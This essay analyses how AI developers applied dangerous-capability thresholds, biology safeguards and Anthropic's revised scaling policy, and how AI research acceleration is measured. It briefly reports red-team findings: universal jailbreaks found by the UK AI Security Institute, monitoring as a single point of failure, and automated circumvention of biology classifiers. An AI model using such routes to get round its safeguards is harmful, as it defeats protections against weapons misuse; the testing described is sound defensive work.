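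The company expected the classifiers to need only a moderate amount of extra computing power but to sometimes block legitimate questions. It described the arrangement as provisional and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had a similar "High" threshold in biology, which a model reached if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway.

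On many tests, agent did about as well as o3, a model OpenAI had released in April. Agent was the best OpenAI model at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert's 42%. On questions about hands-on knowledge, every model tested beat the 63% scored by a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. On a third test, which covered troubleshooting virology experiments, agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them scored above the human average.

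The clearest improvement came on work that required searching through many publications. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave agent ten questions of this kind that o3 usually got wrong. Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also thought that agent could remove some practical obstacles for a malicious user. Seven other experts each spent several hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students with laboratory experience, and warned that its mistakes could delay even a fairly experienced person by months.

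OpenAI justified acting by arguing that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. This is a good principle, because a developer that asked only whether each model was much more dangerous than the last might never respond. But it also makes the date of the decision look rather arbitrary. OpenAI had not explained convincingly why o3 was below the threshold in April, and the scores in July were not very different. Agent's better research skills may have prompted the decision, or the company may have been more willing to apply the label once it had the safeguards. The published tests are compatible with either explanation.

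OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and used two other models to check all of the agent's traffic. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second flagged answers as too dangerous to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI could also ban users and report extreme cases to the police. It planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

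OpenAI changed this system before release in response to outside testing. Over four rounds, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute had seen the company's private policy text and the reasoning of its monitoring model, which made attacks easier to find. FAR.AI, which also tested the system, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the monitoring might be a single point of failure. These fixes weaken Alfour's claim that external evaluation had never constrained a model before release, although the launch still went ahead.

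OpenAI also compared the scores of people without a biology background on written quizzes about two known biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. The average was higher with ChatGPT agent on one quiz (50.5% versus 44.7%) and slightly lower on the other (36.9% versus 37.8%). OpenAI took some reassurance from this, but it had designed the study to detect only a large effect. The participants also used a version close to the finished product, whereas Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards for its trial. OpenAI's result is therefore better evidence about ChatGPT agent with its safeguards than about what the underlying model could do if someone got past them.

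Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections. For its next major release, GPT-5, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version as High in biology as a precaution.

### Stronger models and a second threshold

By 2026 Anthropic called the ability to help novices with known chemical or biological weapons "CB-1". In July it still said it was being conservative in attributing CB-1 to its models, because it found it hard to be sure that any model had reached the threshold. But it had not used its right to withdraw the protections, and the ASL-3 classifiers had become standard on its recent frontier models.

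A second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons and better-equipped attackers. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing a novel weapon, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy one without hiring a leading specialist.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. In the *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

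This sounds close to a threshold Anthropic had described a year earlier. The Claude 4 system card associated ASL-4, the next level of protection, with models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might well have met that description. Such a model can still fall short of CB-2, because speeding up a team's work is easier than replacing its scarcest expert. The two descriptions differ somewhat, and Anthropic had called its ASL-4 work preliminary. Still, it is hard to say that Mythos 5 would have been below the threshold as Anthropic understood it in 2025.

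Anthropic added safeguards anyway. Fable 5 had new classifiers that covered biology and chemistry more broadly than the old ones. Where its safety classifiers took effect, it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8. The company explained that models of this class carried a substantial risk of helping malicious users, and admitted it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal. It released Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend important software.

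So the strongest new protections for biology came with a model that Anthropic judged had not crossed the next threshold. That is a good outcome if the company will act before it has to. It also suggests that the formal threshold no longer determined the response, which makes the next response harder for outsiders to predict.

In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed this decision, noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. Anthropic was apparently judging stronger models with tests it had introduced for a weaker one.

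### The dispute over Opus 5

Between those two releases, on 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 to the public and again decided that it was below CB-2. One critic agreed with the conclusion but thought the reasoning deeply flawed. The critic said that Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on nearly every automated biology test, and that Anthropic had no time to run studies with people. The company relied instead on its impression that Opus 5 was generally the weaker model, and on an early version's poorer performance on one long biological task.

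Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 supports much of this. The company acknowledged that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, and slightly better on some, but cited additional evidence that Mythos was still stronger in biology. The card's listed results for Opus 5 are from automated tests, while the Mythos 5 card also had a section on tests run with people.

Anthropic's stated policy, however, gives a different reason for the missing human studies than the critic does. Under the policy, Anthropic may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Time may also have been short, but the policy does not depend on that.

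The policy was weak in this case because skipping the trial required Anthropic to believe that Opus 5 was no more dangerous than Mythos 5, and the automated tests had not settled whether that was true in biology. A model that is weaker at most things can still be better at one, particularly if its developer has given it more training in that area. The critic assumed that Anthropic had given Opus 5 more training in biology. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought instead that the model was less capable in the most worrying areas, including biological threats, partly because the company had avoided relevant training.

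Because Anthropic had judged that Opus 5 posed no greater biological or chemical risk than Mythos 5, it also gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. In that decision, it did not list the broader biology classifiers it had added to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. If Fable 5 needed those classifiers, Opus 5 arguably needed them too, since its biology scores were similar.

The critic suggested a low-cost improvement for cases where automated tests cannot distinguish between two models. A developer could run a short study with people on a task where it expects the supposedly stronger model to do much better. If the expected gap did not appear, the developer would have reason to run the full trial. Otherwise, it could at least say plainly that it was unsure.

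### What novices managed in a laboratory

All these decisions were based on substitutes for the real activity, mostly written answers. Anthropic acknowledged that its planning trial was much less informative than a realistic scenario, because writing a plan does not require materials, persistence or manual skill. Experts it consulted disagreed about how much of an obstacle practical skill would be.

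In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the randomised laboratory trial of mid-2025 models that CSIS cites. The trial had 153 novice participants, and 5.2% of those with a model completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without one.

The trial was too small to show that the precautions of 2025 were unnecessary, though a developer that had waited for this result might have concluded that they were. With groups of roughly equal size, the percentages correspond to about four people and five people. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of success rates, so the models could have made success much less likely or nearly tripled it. The trial's secondary estimate also had a wide interval, which included both no benefit and a considerable one.

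The trial is better evidence against the stronger claim that models with high scores on written tests would quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, since most participants failed with or without help. It also gives some reason to discount the planning trial, in which Opus 4 more than doubled people's scores, because writing a good plan may not be the hardest part. These results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, or about trained scientists, who may gain more because they can recognise a model's mistakes and already have the manual skills.

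It was still reasonable to act on the weaker tests. Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4 nine months before Hong and colleagues published. Its safeguards blocked a narrow range of answers and used a moderate amount of computing power, which is a small burden for protection against a rare disaster. The same evidence would be a much weaker argument for abandoning a model or keeping it from everyone, so a developer considering either would want a larger laboratory trial first. But such trials take months, and by the time one is finished, the developer will have replaced the models it tested.

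### Protection, or the terms of release

NTI's *Risky Business* called OpenAI's decision to rate ChatGPT agent as High a significant step and described the company's approach as putting safety and security first. There is good support for this view. Anthropic built its ASL-3 defences early because it expected its policy to require them soon, and OpenAI had been preparing for more than a year. Without the thresholds, both companies might still have added some protection, but probably later and less thoroughly. The safeguards annoyed some legitimate users, but both companies kept them on later models.

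The sceptical view is that the thresholds affected only how companies released their models, not whether they released them. Each company wrote its own threshold, chose the tests, interpreted the scores and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. When a score passed the line set for a test but didn't seem to matter, the company set the test aside, as Anthropic did with its multiple-choice virology test. Outsiders found faults in the safeguards but had no say in whether the launch went ahead.

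The sceptics are right about who was in control, but the protections were still real. Stein-Perlman expected test results to have little effect on safeguards or release. In biology he was too pessimistic about safeguards, though the public versions of these models all went on sale. Nobody knows how much danger the safeguards removed. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare, so a year without one is little evidence that the safeguards work, and someone Claude refuses may find another model that answers.

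These cases were also relatively easy for the developers, because the safeguards were ready when the models were. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required it to delay a model that crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready, but the release of Opus 4 did not test that commitment.

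## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its change in 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model unless it had adequate safeguards in place. If a model was ready before its safeguards, the company would have to wait.

Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, before any model had forced it to wait.

The promise had never been absolute. In its 2023 proposal for such policies, METR suggested an exception for when pausing would let careless developers get ahead of careful ones. A company could then continue if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger and told its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. If another developer was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic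 might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

Under these rules Anthropic would stop by default, and if it wanted to continue it first had to make an alarming public admission.

### A looser "if"

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy, keeping the promise but changing how it would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. The first version had specified tests in advance, set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, and called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the model tested and a dangerous one. The second version required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, and left the choice of tests to the staff. The maximum interval between full assessments rose from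 three months to six.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which includes notes on every earlier version, gives the reasons. Tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The science also wasn't good enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

The objection is that this made the condition in an if-then commitment less precise. An outsider can compare a score with a published line, but can't easily check a claim that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. In Anthropic's favour, the new rule required the company to show that a model was safe enough, as Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to do. But Anthropic also judged whether it had shown this. The rewrite allowed decisions like the one Anthropic made the following year, when it released Claude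 Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 despite two worrying scores.

The rewrite also downgraded the threshold for models able to copy themselves and adapt without human help. The first policy would have required ASL-3 protections for such a model. Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not require those protections. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3.

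There was already some doubt about whether Anthropic had followed its own rules on autonomy. In its latest evaluations, it had replaced the tasks that the policy listed as placeholders, a change that on one reading required amending the policy. On its web page of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) called the old wording ambiguous and defended the new tasks as a stronger test of the same benchmark, work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

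Anthropic may well have been right about both the tasks and the threshold. The ability to set up a copy on a rented server is alarming mainly because of what a more capable model might do with it. The company also maintained that none of the models it kept under ASL-2 had reached a harmful threshold. But once a developer has replaced the test and then downgraded the threshold, outsiders have no good way to check whether a model would have crossed the original threshold.

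Anthropic admitted three other lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left some basic elicitation techniques out of certain tests, and used tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of this had created much risk, which seems fair. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between evaluations, tracking gaps in elicitation and dropping the fixed buffer. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

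### Two amendments before ASL-3

Anthropic amended the policy twice more in the two months before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. That commitment would have required it to say how it would recognise an ASL-4 model around the time it released an ASL-3 one. Anthropic argued that models do not gain dangerous abilities in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

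The second amendment came on 14 May, shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4, and concerned theft of the model's weights. The only insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 security had been highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic now put all sophisticated insiders outside it, whether or not they worked for a state. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to allow this. It also reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing the weights hardly changed the risk.

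Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea for these policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has since described confusion inside the company about what the standard required. Some colleagues thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on outgoing data that it worked hard to build.

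Just before the deadline, the company chose a version of the requirement that was not very demanding over one it could not meet in time. The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had succeeded in some ways, chiefly by pushing the company to build its classifiers and encouraging other developers to adopt similar frameworks. The company had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous, as the biological tests had shown. The federal government had meanwhile come to care more about competitiveness than safety.

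The requirements were also much harder to meet at higher safety levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that no company could currently protect a model's weights against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. According to the report, doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

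Anthropic therefore gave up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if one developer stopped and the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

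The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that use or theft of the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely |
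| Helping expert teams to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and brief policymakers | The same argument, but good enough to hold against well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage by a model that has wide access to sensitive systems | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier |
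| Automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams | Security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests and outside review | Protection against leading states and against insiders, including the chief executive |

Anthropic expected to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, though it would not guarantee this. It stated no such expectation for the more dangerous abilities, which involve more destructive weapons and automated research. For those, its plan includes only steps it is certain it can take, while its recommendation describes what it thinks safety requires.

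Anthropic was abandoning a promise to pause that some of its competitors had never made. Several of the frameworks METR compared gave no conditions for halting development.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 contains two commitments to delay, both of which apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that can help design a new biological weapon triggers neither commitment unless it can also speed up AI research this much.

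The first applies if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own model. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

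This leaves out the case that originally worried Anthropic, where a rival is close behind and its precautions are poor or unknown. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, neither commitment applies today. Anthropic would also need good evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, and when that evidence is missing, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic.

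Previously, Anthropic had to stop unless a rival was reaching the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. It can now continue even if it reaches a threshold first, as long as it does not have a clear lead and cannot be confident that all its rivals are careful.

Anthropic has amended the policy several times since. In April, after readers asked for clarification, it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. This gives some indication of the company's intentions, but it had always been free to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, version 3.4, records two further changes to the definition of automated research. One specified that AI progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. The other excluded cases where progress holds steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Each may be a sensible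 clarification, but the delay commitments depend on a closely related definition, so narrowing it can also narrow the circumstances in which Anthropic has promised to stop.

The threshold for new biological weapons also changed. The February version covered models that could significantly help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", among others, to make weapons much worse than COVID-19. Anthropic revised it on 26 May to match the threat more closely, and two weeks later judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the revised threshold. Anthropic also admitted that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That might have put the model over the February threshold, depending on how destructive the weapons were.

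This looks bad, but Anthropic had less reason to move the line than it would have had a year earlier, because crossing it now meant extending existing protections to more uses instead of pausing. Anthropic extended them anyway for the public version of the model.

### Reports and goals in place of a stopping point

Anthropic replaced the old requirement with two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic must describe the dangers of all its released models, and of internal ones that add significant risk, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,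 which has a role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic must then also describe in the report what it did to warn the public and seek regulation.

That constrains how Anthropic explains itself, but the company could still proceed after a report concluded that the risk is high, provided the right people signed the report.

Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers would see an almost complete version and publish their opinion, which could be damaging, but they could not block anything. They would receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict might come after the decision. Karnofsky defended the late start by saying that Anthropic had almost no experience with such reviews and that qualified reviewers without social or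 financial ties to its staff are hard to find. The company was already running trial reviews. In April it gave the trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewer.

Employees are the other check. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, partly so that they could object if it withheld too much from the public version. Since July, it has had to show the complete report to only 200 employees, because some of the material is too sensitive to circulate more widely. That is still a lot of potential critics, but Anthropic chooses which employees see the report.

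The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards and other protections. Anthropic grades its own progress and may change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it is failing to meet them. The results so far are respectable. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company did this with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success when it set the goal. Another early goal was to launch some ambitious security projects, which is much easier than finishing them.

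According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October roadmap also includes a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. The roadmap does not require Anthropic to delay a model if it misses a goal.

### Karnofsky's case against binding promises

Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025 and took significant responsibility for it. He thought the old policy was harming Anthropic's safety work and wished the company had acted sooner.

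He had never expected such policies to produce a long voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on protections, give regulators something tested to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He thought these goals required only that a company would be embarrassed to miss its own standard. His best example of success is the biological classifiers, which needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made them as robust without the policy, although he isn't sure they were worth all the effort.

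The next level required protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development, potentially for years, or slowing it just as much. Nobody expected to meet the deadline, so it did not make people work harder. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement never applied.

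He also thought the promise distorted the evaluations. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have done the company enormous damage with little benefit to the public, so he felt great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable decision as a result. A company that promises a stronger response has more to lose from an honest test result. Critics usually have to infer this problem, but he described it as an insider.

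If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should have found it easier to admit danger after February 2026. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic was frank about the dangers of Mythos 5, but still placed every model below the threshold for new biological weapons.

He argued against a company pausing alone because there is a long period in which it cannot prove either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Nine months after introducing ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. If Anthropic stopped development in such a period, he expected politicians to think it deluded and competitors to raise money and recruit more easily. He could imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but was not confident he could define them in advance.

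Some readers thought Anthropic had given up on persuading people without really trying. One argued that the point of having a safety-minded company at the frontier was that it could now announce that its old commitments to pause were taking effect, that nobody could tell whether the models were dangerous, and that governments or the leading developers had to agree on something. In this reader's view, the lack of consensus was unsurprising because Anthropic had made no public sacrifice large enough to make others take notice. Neither side can prove its case, because no leading company has tried such a pause to see whether governments would listen.

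Another reader complained that the thresholds had been vague from the start, and that Anthropic should not have been surprised when they turned out to be ambiguous. A defender asked who had proposed better ones at the time, and nobody in that discussion produced a set that had proved adequate. The first reader answered that writing better thresholds was the job of the people building the technology, and that they shouldn't build it if they couldn't do that.

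### Whether a revisable promise is a commitment

Many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause. One critic said that Anthropic employees had described it to him that way in more than a dozen conversations, often contrasting it with vaguer assurances about not advancing the frontier of AI. He argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a condition if it can delete that condition when the time comes. Whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders thought it was a good idea, which the policy had not mentioned.

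An employee who had defended the policy replied that it had stated clearly where the lines were, and that whether Anthropic might later move them was a separate question. That is true, but to know whether the company would stop, people needed to know both where the lines were and whether Anthropic might move them.

Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to get the wrong impression and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned in the text that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also denied that it could revise the policy whenever it liked, since this revision had taken about a year of hard work. He wanted revisions to remain somewhat difficult, but less difficult than this one. Above all, he wanted people to judge a change on its merits, without presuming that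 a company does wrong whenever it loosens a commitment.

A year of internal argument would probably stop an executive from dropping a safeguard in the week before a launch. It would not protect a promise about models several years away, and the higher safety levels were promises of that kind. Karnofsky's last request is also hard to reconcile with his account of why the policies worked. If companies keep their standards because falling short is embarrassing, then critics enforce those standards by making it embarrassing. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in his review of the new version, and added that Karnofsky seemed to treat the angry reaction as another reason to get rid of commitments.

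Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He credited it for saying so openly, before it had a model it wanted to release in violation of the old rules. He did not think it should pause merely because it had once said it would, but he wanted it to stop using the word "commitment" for what were now intentions. He also doubted that a list of goals would motivate the company as strongly as the prospect of having to pause. He still expected Anthropic to behave better than its policy required.

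GovAI was less critical. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, and thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the policy and how other developers reacted. METR's Chris Painter liked the published reports and goals. He also told TIME, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, that the change showed Anthropic going into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried about "frog-boiling", in which a company without a fixed limit accepts a little more danger each time and never reaches an obvious moment to stop.

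Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause when a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on threshold judgements suggests that the company might have struggled to recognise when that had happened. The new policy makes it easier to be candid about danger, but in most circumstances it leaves the company free to continue.

Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this costly. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he said no security or safety risk had prompted the training delay.

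## Automated AI research: a threshold measured again and again

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic's firm promises to delay cover only models that can roughly double the pace of AI progress. Whether it has to keep those promises depends on how it measures that pace. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR tried several methods of measuring AI's contribution to AI research. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met a closely related threshold, but this did not oblige it to stop anything.

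### Why faster research is treated as dangerous

AI research still takes a lot of human labour, much of it spent adjusting settings, running tests and trying to get more out of the same hardware. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes what might happen if an AI system could do this research as well as a top human scientist. A company could run thousands or even millions of copies, whereas Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, thinks fewer than a hundred people are behind today's biggest advances. The copies would produce a better model, which would do the next round of research faster still. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Strictly, the term means that AI builds its own successor without human involvement.

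Faster AI research is dangerous indirectly, because other dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has built protections against them. OpenAI warned in its 2023 framework that a burst of progress could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that testers would also have less time to check each model before it started helping to build the next one. By the time they found a dangerous flaw, the model might already have helped train its successor.

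Developers have more reason to resist acting on automated AI research than on biology. Few customers want detailed advice about viruses, so Anthropic could block it without losing much business. But Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to speed up their own research, and their own staff use the models for it, so classifiers on the public product would not help. An effective response would have to limit what the company does internally, and the company would lose an advantage over its rivals.

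### Where the two companies put their thresholds

Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a single threshold for models that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. By the following spring, Anthropic had split this into two thresholds, and dramatic acceleration required at least ASL-4 security, one level above what Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and the fixed security requirement.

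*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, under the current wording, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the baseline pace. AI, and not just extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

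It made sense to stop asking whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, because a model that was hopeless at half of that job could still transform a laboratory by doing the other half very fast. But evaluators can test whether a model does a job, whereas they have to estimate a change in the pace of research from the company's history, and then estimate how much of that change AI caused.

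OpenAI's wording changed in a similar direction. In 2023 it put AI research in a broad category called model autonomy, along with a model's ability to survive and copy itself. In April 2025 it gave self-improvement its own category. A model would reach "High" if it helped OpenAI's researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It would reach "Critical" if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the pace criterion for Critical is a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one.

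### Code, tasks and an "intern"

Some of the most widely quoted figures are about code. According to Scientific American, Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, up from a few percent before the company released its coding tool in early 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago.

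AI speeds up research less than it speeds up coding, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which staff spend 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nonetheless calculated from Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him, and he noted that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

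Anthropic also built an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Claude "leads" work at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

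The index is closer to what people worry about than a count of lines of code, but it measures how Anthropic divides its work, not how fast the work goes. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to assess work done by AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Six months of growth is weak evidence for such a forecast, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

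In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains an AI system. The speed-up Claude achieved rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. The test gives a clear score, but a human has already decided what to improve and how to measure success, which can be most of the difficulty in real research.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Such a system sounds fairly close to the assistant in OpenAI's High threshold, though it could do a few days' work under direction and still be less useful than an experienced engineer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI next aims to have a model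 by March 2028 that can make further progress in deep learning.

### From activity to pace

To judge whether progress has sped up, Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single number, using its own version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. It then plots its best models over time and looks for a change in slope. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the trend rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which put it roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, scored within about a point of the trend.

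A doubling on this index would mean gaining about 27 points a year and continuing to do so, which one model above the line does not establish. Anthropic also has to decide whether AI was responsible. It interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public. The method also detects changes late, because if Mythos Preview was itself speeding up research, the effect would appear only in the scores of later models.

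The cause of an acceleration matters, even if asking about it can also delay action, because people can speed up progress for a while by inventing a better training method, without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

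In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, but it found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It published the 26% figure the same month. The two findings are compatible, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the company's overall progress.

### When the measurements run out

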